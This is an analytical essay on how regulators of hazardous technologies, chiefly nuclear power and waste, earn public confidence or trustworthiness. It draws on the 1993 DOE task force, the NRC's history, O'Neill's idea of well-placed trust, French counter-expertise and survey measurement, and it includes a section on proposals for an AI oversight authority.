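The Department of Energy commissioned the most detailed American study of how an agency could earn confidence. In 1991 Secretary James Watkins asked a task force how the Department could strengthen public trust and confidence in its civilian waste programme. The political scientist Todd La Porte chaired the task force and Daniel Metlay directed its work. Its members all came from outside the Department and included a utility executive, a vice president of the World Wildlife Fund and the head of a council of Indian tribes. Over 27 months they heard from nearly 100 representatives of governments, campaign groups and the Department, and surveyed affected parties and the Department's staff and contractors.

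The Secretary of Energy Advisory Board's unanimous report, *Earning Public Trust and Confidence* (1993), found widespread distrust of the Department of Energy and called it "not irrational". The members expected the distrust to last a long time. They also thought the Department would have to do things that an agency with a good reputation could skip, and that its behaviour and results would matter far more than its organisational structure.

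La Porte (1994), in *Presentation to the Nuclear Waste Technical Review Board*, defined the terms behind this advice. He defined trust as the belief that others intend to take one's interests into account, even when one can neither evaluate nor stop what they do. Confidence was the judgement that they are competent and able to keep their commitments, even when this takes considerable effort. An institution was trustworthy if it merited both. This standard required more than confidence, so a waste agency with excellent engineers but no concern for the people of Nevada would not have met it.

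The task force's conditions for trustworthiness covered both the agency's dealings with outsiders and its internal conduct. It had to:

- involve states, tribes, communities and campaign groups early and continuously, answer them candidly, and use at least some of their suggestions;
- keep its agreements unless an open process, established in advance, changed them;
- send its most senior leaders to meet the public regularly, and keep a permanent presence in the host area that paid its share of local taxes;
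- negotiate benefits for the host community, and give it resources to detect and respond to unexpected costs;
- maintain its staff's competence through rigorous training, and meet reasonable technical targets and schedules;
- reward employees who found and reported problems before outsiders did;
- include outsiders in its internal reviews of possible errors;
- make somebody responsible for keeping all this up.

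Several of the detailed recommendations would have required more time and money from the Department. It was to postpone deadlines rather than lower quality, design a repository that would exceed the regulator's safety standards by a substantial margin, and prepare for the possibility that Yucca Mountain, the site in Nevada, would prove unsuitable. Preparing for that possibility matters because an agency with only one site has a strong motive not to find anything wrong with it.

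The task force also recommended, more debatably, that the Department prefer technical options whose consequences it could explain persuasively to the public. A design that outsiders can understand is easier for them to check. But the easiest design to explain may not be the safest, in which case an agency that chose it for that reason would give up some safety to gain public confidence.

The members claimed only that if the Department took their advice, it would show it was worthy of trust. They did not promise that the advice would work, and they accepted that some people would never trust the Department because they opposed its mission, on principle or as a tactic.

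In *Hazards and institutional trustworthiness*, LaPorte and Metlay (1996) later turned the work into a more general account of how public organisations could recover trust. They added the problem of institutional constancy, or keeping an organisation to its commitments over very long periods. The problem is acute for nuclear waste, because even well-founded confidence in the present managers is a poor guide to the managers of 2150.

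### Separating promotion from regulation

From the 1950s until 1974, a single American agency, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), both promoted civilian nuclear power and regulated it. Merrifield (2000), then a commissioner of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, told an industry conference how this dual role had affected attitudes at the AEC. In 1955, AEC member Willard Libby said the "great hazard" was that unnecessary regulation would end nuclear power before it got started. In 1970, the AEC announced that it would build a permanent waste repository in an abandoned salt mine near Lyons, Kansas, although it had not thoroughly investigated the geology and groundwater. Opponents challenged the site, and by 1972 it was clear that they had been right.

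The Lyons case fits the claim that promoters make poor regulators, since an agency that wants an industry to grow has a motive to announce solutions early. But it does not prove the claim, because scientists, journalists and members of Congress were also pressing the AEC for a waste policy, and an agency with no promotional role might have hurried too.

The AEC's safety research had a similar problem. Guerra and Khlaaf (2025) recount in *Fission for Algorithms*, a report for the AI Now Institute, that the AEC's chairman, Glenn Seaborg, commissioned two safety studies while trying to restore the credibility of civilian nuclear power. The second, the *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975, introduced probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates the likelihood and consequences of severe accidents. This was an advance, and it drew attention to unlikely sequences of failures that designers had neglected.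 But the study overlooked several causes of accidents, including earthquakes and ageing equipment, and the NRC moved away from it in 1979. Readers who knew that the AEC wanted to restore nuclear power's credibility had reason to wonder whether the omissions were innocent.

Congress abolished the AEC in the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974. The NRC took over regulation in January 1975, while research and promotion went to another agency that later became part of the Department of Energy. After the split, an inspector who closed a plant would no longer be undermining her own agency's mission to promote nuclear power.

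The regulator still faced some pressure under the new arrangement. Merrifield said the NRC got essentially all of its budget from the companies it regulated, and that some people in the industry wanted it to cut its staff and rules. He warned them that Americans would not tolerate a nuclear industry without a "strong, credible regulator". This gives companies a selfish reason to want strict supervision, because weakening the NRC also gives the public less reason for confidence in their reactors. But a company facing a costly repair this year may still prefer a weaker inspector.

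### Confidence as a performance goal

In its strategic plan for 2000 to 2005, the NRC made increasing public confidence one of its four performance goals. The others were to maintain safety, to reduce unnecessary burdens on industry, and to make its own work more effective, efficient and realistic.

Merrifield's speech that year shows how easily a regulator with such a goal can drift back towards promotion. He wanted the NRC to explain its decisions promptly and to answer misleading claims, such as the description of spent-fuel casks as "mobile Chernobyls". He called silence a disservice to "our licensees", the agency's staff and the American people. He also treated confidence in the NRC, confidence in the safety of nuclear power and support for a particular plant as much the same thing.

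A regulator should correct false or exaggerated statements about safety. It is neutral only if it corrects the industry's exaggerations as readily as those of the industry's critics. If it corrects only the critics, it is doing public relations for the industry, even if every correction is accurate.

The NRC's next plan, for 2004 to 2009, included openness as a goal but dropped public confidence as a separate one. A good argument for the change is that an agency can decide to publish its documents and hold its meetings in public, but confidence also depends on newspapers, accidents abroad and the public's general view of government. An agency that has to raise confidence may also be tempted to hide its mistakes. But an agency can publish thousands of documents that nobody outside the industry can follow, so it can't tell from its openness alone whether people have what they need to judge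 its work.

The NRC later began to mention confidence in its plans again. By 2016 its vision was to be a "trusted, independent, transparent, and effective nuclear regulator", as the commissioner reported in Nuclear Plant Journal. Its 2022–2026 plan included a goal of inspiring stakeholder confidence in the NRC. That wording is better than the 2000 version in one respect, because it specifies that the confidence should be in the regulator.

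### The industry's check on competence

A regulator usually sets minimum standards, and a nuclear plant can meet them while its managers grow careless. After the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to press one another to do better. Its teams, which include staff from other companies, visit each plant about every two years and rate how well the company runs it. The institute shares the ratings with the utilities' chief executives, and a bad rating can raise a plant's insurance costs.

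The companies take part because one company's failure harms them all. Merrifield said lapses at the Indian Point 2 plant in New York had eroded confidence in the other 102 American reactors. A rival operator therefore has a reason to object to bad practice, as well as the expertise to notice it.

INPO keeps its plant ratings confidential, which limits its value as a basis for public confidence. Secrecy encourages managers to speak frankly to their peers, but it also prevents residents from learning how the institute rates their local plant. INPO may well make operators more competent, but the public gets evidence of this only indirectly, through visible improvements in performance.

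### What a trusted regulator needs

The Nuclear Energy Agency's *The Characteristics of a Trusted Nuclear Regulator* (2024) states that regulators need the public's confidence but "do not need to seek acceptance of nuclear activities per se". This is the clearest official statement of that position. The Agency is an intergovernmental body, and officials from several national regulators helped to write the booklet.

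The case for confidence rests on a division of labour. Governments set energy policy, operators have the main responsibility for safety, and regulators make sure that operators meet it. Under this arrangement, a regulator fails if people cannot believe what it tells them about their country's existing reactors, but not if the country votes to close them.

The booklet groups the qualities of a trusted regulator under five headings:

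- independent and objective;
- competent and credible;
- open and transparent;
- honest and impartial;
- fair and engaged.

The Nuclear Energy Agency uses "trust" broadly to mean the belief that an institution will behave as well as one expects, and treats it as nearly the same as confidence. Regulators should identify everyone affected by or interested in a decision, wherever they live, and show how public comments influenced their work. Their own staff should feel able to raise concerns. A regulator also needs to establish its reputation before an emergency. If a reactor leaked and officials told residents to stay indoors, the residents would have only minutes to decide whether to believe them.

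Regulators wrote this guidance largely for themselves, and most would agree with all five headings. The headings are less helpful when two of them conflict. For instance, a regulator that meets often with a plant's neighbours is more engaged, but the plant's owner may begin to question its impartiality. The guidance also assumes that regulators are free to act independently, but governments can limit that freedom.

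### The 2025 order and the NRC's independence

On 23 May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, "Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission". In it he complained that the NRC had protected Americans from remote risks instead of promoting safe and abundant nuclear energy. Of the reactors the NRC had authorised since 1978, only two had entered commercial operation. The order required a decision on any new reactor within 18 months and a complete revision of the NRC's rules by November 2026. It provided for staff cuts but allowed the teams that license new reactors to grow.

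The order also told the NRC to reconsider two principles of radiation protection. The linear no-threshold model assumes that any dose of radiation carries a risk proportional to its size. The "as low as reasonably achievable" principle requires operators to reduce doses below the legal limit where they reasonably can. Guerra and Khlaaf object that nobody has produced a well-researched and tested alternative to either. They connect the pressure for faster approval to AI companies' demand for electricity, and note that some of these companies have invested in the nuclear firms meant to supply them. They think the changes reduce the regulator's independence and could cause lasting distrust of nuclear power.

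The order's defenders have a reasonable case on cost and delay. Rejecting a reactor avoids the risk of a leak, but a coal plant may run in its place, and its smoke kills people. Defenders can also argue that voters should be able to change regulatory policy through the president they elect. In June 2025 Trump dismissed NRC commissioner Christopher Hanson, who said he had been given no cause. People who think elected leaders should control every agency would see this as ordinary accountability.

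The democratic argument is much stronger for general standards than for individual cases. Elected leaders can legitimately decide how much a country should spend to prevent a death from radiation. But whether the welds in a particular reactor meet the standard is a factual question, and an inspector's answer is less reliable if she might lose her job over it. Much of the damage to confidence therefore depends on whether commissioners can still refuse a licence that the president wants them to grant. The deadlines could also make safety checks less reliable. An agency with enough staff could meet them by organising its work better, but an understaffed one could meet them only by checking less.

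### Competence, payment and vigilance

The case for confidence usually rests on a competent developer, the money to pay for harm, and a vigilant regulator. This formula seems to have no single author, but Canada's 1996 Policy Framework for Radioactive Waste contains most of its parts. It made the producers and owners of waste responsible for funding, managing and operating the facilities they needed, and the federal government responsible for regulating and overseeing them. But the framework did not present this division of duties as an answer to what the public needs.

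An insurer came closer to the full formula in testimony to Canada's parliament in November 2009, saying that excellent regulatory oversight and excellent operator responsibility, "coupled with responsible insurers of high-quality capital", would meet the public's requirements for good protection (openparliament.ca, 2009). Insurers naturally think insurance is important, and "responsibility" is vaguer than competence. The full formula is best understood as combining such statements with the task force's demand for competence and the lesson Congress drew from the AEC.

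Company competence, liability and inspection make up for one another's weaknesses. A competent company can still have an accident, and liability then provides compensation for the victims. Liability does too little to deter a company that cannot afford to pay damages, so inspectors have to insist on further precautions. Inspectors will still miss some faults that only the company's own engineers could find.

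In their 1987 article "How Fair Is Safe Enough?", Rayner and Cantor argued that people deciding about a technology care less about the size of the risk than about whether they can trust the institutions managing it, whether they accept the principle for dividing liability for the costs of an accident, and whether they accept the procedure for obtaining society's consent.

The two lists overlap less than they seem to. Competence and vigilance together cover much of what Rayner and Cantor mean by trust. On liability, the confidence formula concerns whether victims can be compensated, while Rayner and Cantor ask whether those affected think the rule is fair. If taxpayers guaranteed full compensation for any reactor accident, the formula's condition would largely be met, but people might still object that the company keeps the profits while they bear the losses. The formula has no counterpart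 to consent.

Leaving out consent takes away a community's power to say no, and may also make projects worse. A developer that might be refused has to find out what people object to, and may move a road or change a design to satisfy them. If it needs only a good safety record and a licence, it can ignore objections that have nothing to do with safety.

A government that drops consent may also lose some public confidence. According to *Acceptable risk as a psychological judgment*, people's views of danger, of the managers' ability and honesty, and of the fairness of burdens and procedures influence one another. A town that had no say in whether it would host a waste store may therefore doubt the operator's safety figures more.

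### An authority that can sanction AI

Knowles and Richards (2021), in *The Sanction of Authority*, give the fullest version of the confidence argument as it applies to artificial intelligence. They criticise the common idea that people will trust AI once they understand how it works. Much research on "explainable AI" tries to show why a program reached a particular decision, which can help a doctor who relies on a diagnostic program or an engineer looking for faults. Most members of the public are in a different position, because banks, employers and government offices use AI on them, often without their knowledge.

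Knowles and Richards explain where the usual model of trust fails. In that model, a person forms a belief about whether something is trustworthy, decides whether to take the risk, and then acts. But ordinary people lack the expertise to assess even one AI system, let alone the many they encounter. They often can't tell what the risks are, and they usually can't refuse a system they distrust. Their distrust therefore does little to make companies improve.

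On this account, people need an expert body with the skills and resources to examine AI systems and the power to punish those responsible for harmful ones. In Lancaster University's *Someone to watch over AI and keep it honest*, Richards compares this with the regulation of food, aviation and medicines. Passengers don't study an aircraft's design before they board, because they trust that a system regulates aviation and punishes breaches of the safety rules.

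The proposal depends heavily on documents. Developers would record how they built and tested a system in a form that outside auditors could check. Regulators would collect past decisions, rather like case law, so that developers knew what had counted as trustworthy. Visible enforcement is essential, because people who see companies break the rules without punishment will stop taking the rules seriously. Citizens could still sue, and their lawsuits would help establish the standards. Knowles warns that if the public has to do the checking, the documents will become another set of terms and conditions that nobody reads.

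Knowles and Richards are right in their main point, that explanations are no substitute for someone with the power to act on them. But they go too far in arguing that explaining a system's inner workings to the public could reduce trust by implying that people have to check the system for themselves. If a program wrongly accuses someone of benefit fraud, she needs to know the reason in order to challenge the accusation, even if there is also a good regulator.

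The argument is theoretical and draws more on the sociology of institutions than on evidence about whether people would trust AI more under such a regulator. The comparison with aviation also makes the argument look stronger than it is. Aviation regulators inherited decades of crash investigations and fairly settled testing methods, and people gained confidence in them while flying became visibly safer. A new AI authority would have to earn confidence before it had a comparable record.

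Another of their suggestions would bring back the problem that Congress tried to solve in 1974. They want the representatives of AI's institutions, which they take to include both companies and regulators, to publicise the removal of harmful systems and to balance this with stories of AI doing good. Such stories are ordinary publicity when a company tells them, but a regulator that told them would be promoting the technology it regulates.

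### Confidence in a project people do not want

Confidence can become a way to impose a technology on people who don't want it. Kasperson observed in 1983 that most technological risks "are not accepted but are imposed". A government could point to a competent developer, ample insurance and a strict regulator, and tell a town that it has no reasonable objection left. But people can still object that a shared waste repository is unjust, however good the regulator is.

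The Energy Department's task force came close to confusing trust with agreement to particular decisions when it called trust "the critical manifestation of the consent" on which American government rests. Trust in a government may show that people accept its right to make decisions, but it does not show that they agree to each one. Voters who trust a mayor, for example, have not agreed to whatever she builds.

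Defenders of confidence can reply that it is a goal for regulators and developers, and that someone else should decide whether a project goes ahead. The Nuclear Energy Agency takes roughly this position when it leaves energy policy to governments. *A social license for nuclear technologies* (2020) describes a case showing that approving a project can be separate from deciding whether it goes ahead. A mosquito control board in the Florida Keys approved a trial of genetically modified mosquitoes, then held a non-binding local referendum. Voters on one island supported the trial while those on another rejected it, and the board and the company followed both results.

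This reply is sound as far as it goes, but it narrows the case for confidence. On this narrower case, regulators should stay out of promotion and developers should prove themselves, but who may refuse the technology is left open. A government that doesn't settle that question will in practice impose the technology wherever the regulator grants a licence.

The formula also leaves out whether a technology's benefits are worth having, because competence, payment and vigilance all concern harm. A factory could satisfy all three while making something nobody needs, and its neighbours could reasonably object to even a tiny risk. Guerra and Khlaaf make this objection to nuclear plants built to power generative AI, which in their view expose the public to more radiation risk without a clear benefit to justify it. A nuclear regulator can judge whether such a plant is safe enough to license, but it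 has no special knowledge of whether the AI is worth the electricity.

Regulators cannot always avoid the question of benefits, because it affects how much safety to demand. The European Commission's original proposal for the AI Act required developers to reduce risks as far as possible. *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (2023) points out that somebody still has to decide when further precautions are no longer worthwhile, even though this requirement seems to avoid political judgements about costs and benefits. The European Parliament's version was more explicit about these judgements and about who was qualified to make them, which is more likely to promote trust, according to the same paper. If an official sets the limit without explaining what she weighed, people may have confidence in her technical skill but be unable to tell whether she gave their interests enough weight.

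## The case for trustworthiness and organised distrust

A regulator can raise public confidence by doing its job better or by publicising itself better, and a poll will not show which caused the rise. Onora O'Neill avoids this problem by not making any public attitude the goal. On her view, those in charge of a hazardous technology should be trustworthy and give people the means to check that they are. A fall in trust afterwards would not necessarily mean that they had failed.

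### Well-placed trust

O'Neill opened her TEDx talk *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?* with three common beliefs that she called misconceived: that trust has declined sharply, that there should be more of it, and that institutions should rebuild it. Against the second, she cited Bernard Madoff, whose clients trusted him with their savings and lost them to his fraud. If more people had trusted him, he would have had more victims. The better aim is well-placed trust, which people give only to the trustworthy. A campaign that raised trust in all nuclear operators equally would help the good ones but endanger people living near the bad ones.

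O'Neill uses "trust" broadly, to cover reliance on someone's competence and reliability as well as their honesty, so it includes much of what Siegrist and his co-authors call confidence. She objects to the idea of rebuilding trust because it is for other people to give. An institution can only be trustworthy and offer evidence of it. "Trustworthiness is more important than trust. Trust is the response," she said in an interview, the Holberg Prize's *What ought we do?*

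People have to be able to use the evidence, so publishing documents is not enough. O'Neill's example was a shop that takes back unwanted goods without asking questions. The shop makes itself vulnerable to its customers, which gives them a reason to believe what it says about its goods. A nuclear operator could do something similar by letting the local council send in its own inspectors without notice.

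O'Neill bases her account on duties not to coerce or deceive, which she takes from Kant. A reviewer of her book *Autonomy and Trust in Bioethics* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews doubted that Kant's actual views could fully support these duties and thought her brief arguments would persuade few sceptics. But the point of the Madoff example doesn't depend on Kant, because anyone who cares about the investors' losses has a reason to prefer well-placed trust to more trust.

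Aiming directly at trust also has a practical drawback. France Stratégie, a policy institute attached to the French prime minister's office, found that official attempts to "restore trust" had often created new obstacles.

### Records and audits

Brennan (2026) applied O'Neill's ideas to the nuclear industry in *Nuclear Power*, an essay for the University of California's Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation. Brennan argued that neither a nuclear company's safety record nor the inspectors who check its work would be enough to make people trust the company.

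He wrote that reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for placing trust. It is not necessary because people often keep trusting an industry after some of its representatives have proved untrustworthy. He said less about why it is insufficient, but he noted that people judge past reliability from limited and inconclusive evidence, and blame one type of reactor for the failures of another. Someone who fears a new Canadian reactor because of Chernobyl makes this mistake, and an engineer who assumes that a new design is safe because the old ones were makes it in reverse.

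A good safety record can also have causes that do not last. If an operator has been careful only because an inspector visited every week, its record will stay clean only until the visits stop. A neighbour therefore needs to know why the plant has been safe, not just that it has been.

Brennan's claim is more convincing about how people behave than about how they should behave. People do trust companies with poor records, but O'Neill would call much of that trust badly placed. Well-placed trust does not require a long history, because the constraints Earle described can partly substitute for one.

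Brennan thought audit could build trustworthiness but not necessarily trust. Each new procedure adds bureaucracy and can make it harder to see who is responsible. People also find it harder to accept the authority of an institution as it grows more complicated, so they may come to distrust the auditor as well as the operator. Strict precautions can also arouse suspicion, since a sceptic may ask why a safe technology needs them.

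He also had little faith in consultation. Opinion polls, public meetings and citizens' juries may give more exposure to people who are already engaged, and a majority can still override a dissenting minority. Nobody could give informed consent to all the risks of every energy source, including the risks of carrying on as before, such as carbon emissions and blackouts. He proposed to stop trying to educate people about reactors and first encourage them to care about the energy problem and feel some ownership of it, so that they would ask the right questions.

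This remedy departs from O'Neill's argument. A sense of ownership is itself a public attitude, and a company could try to produce it with the plant tours and school materials that Japan's nuclear industry used. Brennan also assumed that most mistrust of nuclear power is misplaced. O'Neill's approach requires showing this separately for each operator and regulator.

### Mistrust and distrust

In *Healthy mistrust or complacent confidence?*, Lehtonen, Kojo and colleagues (2021) distinguished mistrust from distrust, which English speakers often confuse. Mistrust comes from doubt or fear. It can lead a person to wait and see, or it can be a deliberate skill for dealing with uncertainty. A villager who mistrusts a waste agency, for example, asks for its groundwater data and reads them. Distrust is a more fundamental suspicion, in which people have lost hope that the other party could prove trustworthy,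 so a villager who distrusts the agency assumes that its data are false.

Mistrust can make a project safer because people who still think they might get an honest answer have a reason to ask. Lehtonen and his co-authors called the useful kind "civic vigilance", a healthy suspicion of those in power. Citizens exercise it when they press a regulator for stricter rules, local councils when they monitor a waste site themselves, and journalists when they investigate official claims. In these terms, most of what supporters call organised distrust is organised mistrust.

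### Two newspapers on nuclear waste

Lehtonen and colleagues looked for civic vigilance in the leading newspapers of Finland and France, two countries that were well advanced in planning a deep repository. Finns report exceptionally high trust in their institutions and in one another, while the French report little. The researchers analysed 135 articles from *Helsingin Sanomat* and 171 from *Le Monde*, published between 2005 and 2018. They examined how each newspaper defined the situation, explained its causes, judged it and suggested what to do. From these elements they identified six recurring frames in the Finnish coverage and seven in the French.

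*Helsingin Sanomat* mostly presented the repository as a well-run, on-schedule project that Finns could be proud of. When Swedish research suggested that copper waste canisters might corrode much faster than expected, the newspaper mentioned the finding but relayed a reply from Posiva, the company building the repository. Posiva said that conditions underground would differ from those in the tests. The most prominent conflict in the newspaper's coverage was a commercial dispute over Posiva's refusal to take another company's waste.

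*Le Monde* repeatedly told its readers that nobody had found a solution to the waste problem. It reported doubts about geology, cost and whether later generations could reverse the decision to bury the waste. It reminded readers of broken promises, including an assurance that a community that approved an underground laboratory would not be agreeing to a repository. It gave critics plenty of space and treated them as necessary whistleblowers.

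The researchers offered two interpretations. The first is that *Le Monde* did its job as a watchdog, while *Helsingin Sanomat* failed to and encouraged unwarranted trust. The second is that vigilance takes a quieter form in Finland, where French-style confrontation could damage the trust its democracy depends on. They thought the second possible but unlikely, mainly because Swedish newspapers have been noticeably more critical, even though Sweden's politics also rest on high trust and its repository design is almost identical to Finland's.

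The Swedish comparison gives good reason to doubt that a trusting country needs a deferential press. The study does not show that critical coverage improved the French project, because the researchers did not examine its effects on policy. They also covered only one newspaper in each country and selected the French articles with software that could not read Finnish. A critical newspaper can also be wrong. *Le Monde* used a sociology thesis to attack the credibility of the waste agency's safety case, and Lehtonen and colleagues called its reading of the thesis controversial.

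A further weakness of the Finnish system is that the host municipality, Eurajoki, relies on the nuclear regulator to judge safety. In 2013 the chairman of its council said that if the regulator considered the plan safe enough, the municipality would take the same position. This is reasonable if the regulator is right, but the council will miss anything the regulator has missed.

### What counter-expertise changed in France

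French critics went further than newspapers by producing their own technical evidence. Topçu (2022), in *From Resistance to Co-Management?*, traced this counter-expertise from the 1970s, using archives, observation of activist meetings and 51 interviews. The counter-expertise began after the government announced in 1974 that it would build 170 reactors by 2000. At the time, the Atomic Energy Commission both helped design the plan and oversaw safety. GSIEN, a group of scientists and trade unionists, studied official reports and in 1977 publicised flaws in the Fessenheim plant's emergency systems.

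After the French authorities played down the fallout from the 1986 Chernobyl accident, citizens working with scientists founded two more organisations, CRIIRAD and ACRO. Both said they were neither for nor against nuclear power. They set up laboratories to measure radioactivity in soil, water and food. Activists exposed breaches of the limits on routine releases from the reprocessing plant at La Hague in Normandy, and illegal storage of low-level waste. Officials found such results hard to dismiss as ideology, and the government eventually accredited the two laboratories to monitor radioactivity.

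Officials also changed how they treated their critics. Topçu found that nuclear agencies in the 1970s mostly refused to debate critical scientists, who they said lacked the relevant expertise. In the 1980s the government gave critics seats on local information commissions, and in the 1990s it invited some to help assess risks. The main example was a group that studied the area around La Hague after an epidemiologist reported a possible increase in childhood leukaemia. *Contestation sociale et organisation de l'expertise scientifique des risques environnementaux et sanitaires* (Godard and Hommel, 2007) described it as one of the most advanced French attempts to open scientific expertise to outside groups.

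It also shows how officials can use participation to quieten critics. The group included experts from GSIEN, CRIIRAD and ACRO but excluded the "angry mothers" who had organised locally. It had too little health data to show whether the plant had caused the cancers, and Topçu reports that the officials who promoted it later admitted they had known this in advance. When officials set up a similar committee for old uranium mines, CRIIRAD refused to join because the committee lacked the means for a real assessment.

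Topçu concluded that expert critics achieve most when others are protesting outside. This is plausible, since an agency has less reason to listen to polite experts if nobody will object when it ignores them. Counter-expertise made more information public and forced officials to answer the critics, but there is much less evidence that it changed the direction of French nuclear policy. By the time the laboratories appeared, reactors already supplied about 70% of the country's electricity, and the critics' demands shifted for some years from abandoning nuclear power to controlling it better.

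Critics also depend on institutions that they can partly trust. *The emergence of mistrustful civic vigilance in Finnish, French, German and Spanish nuclear policies* (Lehtonen, Prades and colleagues, 2022) compared the four countries using interviews and earlier research. It found that strong trust in the idea of the state had hindered counter-expertise in Finland but supported it in France and Germany, while weak trust had undermined it in Spain. One likely explanation is that people have more reason to collect evidence, such as radiation readings, when they think a public authority ought to act on it.

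### Deciding without certainty

Even the best critics and regulators sometimes lack the evidence to settle a question. A regulator may have to decide how much of a chemical a factory can release before anyone knows whether small doses disrupt hormones. The permit will state an exact tonnage even though the science behind it is uncertain. In *Regulatory Trust*, a 2009 law review article, Bratspies asked what could make such a decision legitimate.

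Bratspies's answer combined expertise, stewardship (care for the public interest) and transparency. She also wanted more people to help produce the knowledge behind the decision. For example, workers at the factory may know about leaks that never appear in its records. Their participation can improve the decision, while a meeting held after the regulator has chosen the number can do little more than explain it. She also warned that regulators too often call their opponents irrational and so hide the political choices in their decisions. One such choice is how much uncertainty about hormones a community should tolerate for the sake of jobs, which chemistry cannot determine.

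Bratspies gave an example of how trust can exceed what a regulator can do. Americans may take a dangerous medicine because they trust the Food and Drug Administration, which kept thalidomide off the market. In effect, the agency vouches for the manufacturer. But she cited figures from 2007 showing that food imports had risen by half in a few years while the number of the agency's inspectors had fallen by a fifth. Shoppers who relied on the agency's reputation would not have noticed that it was checking a smaller share of their food.

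Unlike O'Neill, Bratspies wants a reservoir of trust that would help people live with decisions they dislike. The two positions are compatible only if the regulator earns the trust, because unearned trust protects bad decisions as well as good ones.

### When audit becomes ritual

In *The Audit Society* (1997), the best-known criticism of audit, the accounting scholar Michael Power argued that auditors increasingly check an organisation's systems of control instead of its actual work. An auditor might confirm that a plant has a procedure for inspecting welds, and that someone has signed every form, without looking at a weld. Such an audit reassures people even though the plant may be no safer. Some people have a similar worry about audits of AI developers.

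Audit can also displace judgement, as O'Neill herself complained in her 2002 Reith Lectures, *A Question of Trust*. Officials tend to choose performance indicators that are easy to measure, and professionals then work to improve their scores. If a regulator counts completed inspections, an inspector has a reason to finish ten easy ones and avoid the difficult one that might reveal a serious fault.

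O'Neill responded by calling for "intelligent accountability", in which people with relevant expertise and enough independence judge the work and explain their judgement in plain terms. This is better than counting forms, but it is slower and costs more, and the public then has to rely on the experts' judgement. Outside critics offer a partial remedy because they can choose what to check. CRIIRAD and ACRO measured radioactivity in the environment instead of accepting the operator's account. But Topçu notes that to be taken seriously they had to calibrate their instruments against those of the official bodies, so they were not entirely free of official methods.

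### Suspicion without end

Bratspies thought a society organised around distrust would need an overwhelming amount of monitoring. She cited the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who observed that distrust can take so much of a person's strength that little is left for anything else. An engineer who spends every week answering hostile questions has less time to look for faults.

Permanent distrust can also block a good project. In 2013 opponents obstructed the compulsory public debate on the French repository so persistently that it became a farce. Posiva obtained its construction licence in 2015, while the French agency applied for one only in 2023. The two projects differ in too many ways for trust to explain the whole gap, but delay is a problem whatever its cause, because it keeps the waste in temporary stores for longer.

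Supporters can answer that they are defending mistrust, which evidence can satisfy. Asking critics what finding would change their minds is a useful test. If they ask for a second corrosion test, the developer can run one. If nothing about the repository could satisfy them, they may be distrustful or may object to nuclear power itself, a legitimate political position that no safety test can settle. Organised criticism can also coexist with local confidence. A 2016 poll for the French waste agency found that 78% of people near the site trusted the repository's safety, although the agency had an obvious interest in that result.

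A project that goes smoothly is not necessarily cheaper in the end. If the copper canisters turned out to corrode too quickly, the Finns would have been better off arguing more before they built the repository.

### Who decides what is trustworthy

If people need an auditor to tell them whether the operator is trustworthy, they may need somebody else to tell them whether the auditor is. No final judge can end this regress, because people would have to take that judge on trust.

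Several independent checks can make one inspector's errors less serious. If three inspectors each miss one fault in five, and their errors are independent, all three will miss only one fault in 125. But if they all rely on the same report from the operator, they may all miss the same one in five. An outside laboratory that takes its own samples therefore adds more protection than another committee that reads official figures.

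Even with independent checks, a regulator or court has to choose between laboratories that disagree, and a legislature has to decide how much risk is tolerable. Someone also has to pay the critics. If the operator pays them, they may become less critical, and if nobody does, only well-funded groups will be able to check anything. The best arrangement is probably public money that neither the operator nor the regulator can withdraw after an unwelcome finding. Critics should also have to publish their data and methods, since a campaign group can be careless or dishonest too.

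### Common ground with the confidence view

Supporters of confidence and supporters of trustworthiness want many of the same reforms. Both would separate regulation from promotion, protect employees who report faults, and ensure that companies can pay for the harm they cause. Both views are compatible with several of the Energy Department task force's recommendations, such as including outsiders in reviews of possible errors, but neither establishes who may refuse a project.

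O'Neill and the defenders of confidence disagree about what counts as success. Suppose a regulator discovers that its inspectors have overlooked cracks in ten reactors and publishes the finding, and public confidence in it falls sharply. If the regulator's goal was to increase confidence, it has failed. O'Neill would say that it did its duty and that the public now has a more accurate opinion of it. Defenders of confidence should make warranted confidence their goal, which would allow them to agree with her.

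A second disagreement is about who does the checking. The confidence formula relies mainly on an official regulator to watch the developer. Supporters of organised distrust also want outsiders to watch the regulator, with their own data and some means of forcing it to respond.

The confidence view is stronger in an emergency, when people may be hurt if they don't believe an honest regulator. O'Neill can reply, in line with the Nuclear Energy Agency's advice, that the regulator should have established its honesty beforehand. But that may not be enough in a country where officials once lied about fallout. A regulator there has to care whether people believe it, even after it has become trustworthy.

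## How acceptance and confidence are measured

People can oppose a project and still have confidence in its regulator, so researchers need separate questions for acceptance and confidence. An official who wants to raise either one has to know which one a questionnaire measures.

### Survey questions

Pollsters measure acceptance by asking whether people support a technology or would tolerate it near their homes. They measure confidence by asking about a particular organisation and a particular task. These invented questions about a waste store show the difference:

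- "Do you favour or oppose building the store?"
- "Would you be willing to live within ten miles of it?"
- "Are you confident that the company could run it safely?"
- "Are you confident that the regulator would close it if it became unsafe?"

The questions about building the store and living near it measure acceptance, while the others measure confidence in the company's competence and the regulator's vigilance. A small change in wording can turn one kind of question into the other. If the pollster asks "Are you confident enough in the company to have the store in your area?", a resident who admires the company but thinks her region has taken enough waste will say no. The pollster may then wrongly report that she lacks confidence in the company.

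The word "trust" causes a similar problem. In 2002 the polling company MORI surveyed British attitudes to five risks for the University of East Anglia. MrWeb's *Trust in the Government Low in UK* (2003) reported that 32% of people trusted the government "a lot or a little" to tell the truth about climate change, 35% about radioactive waste and 31% about genetically modified food. These answers concern honesty, so they measure trust in the narrow sense. Someone who thinks officials are evasive about radioactive waste may still believe they store it competently. The percentages also combine people who trust the government a lot with people who trust it only a little.

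A good question also specifies whom people are judging. Tuler and Kasperson compare trust in a political system to an onion, with trust in the political community at the core and, moving outward, trust in the rules of democratic politics, in institutions, and in the officials people meet. A resident may trust the inspector who visits her village but distrust the agency that sent him, or trust the agency with money but not with her health. *Measuring trust in social surveys*, a briefing report, finds that survey measures of trust typically have only one dimension and rarely capture the situation in which people have to rely on somebody.

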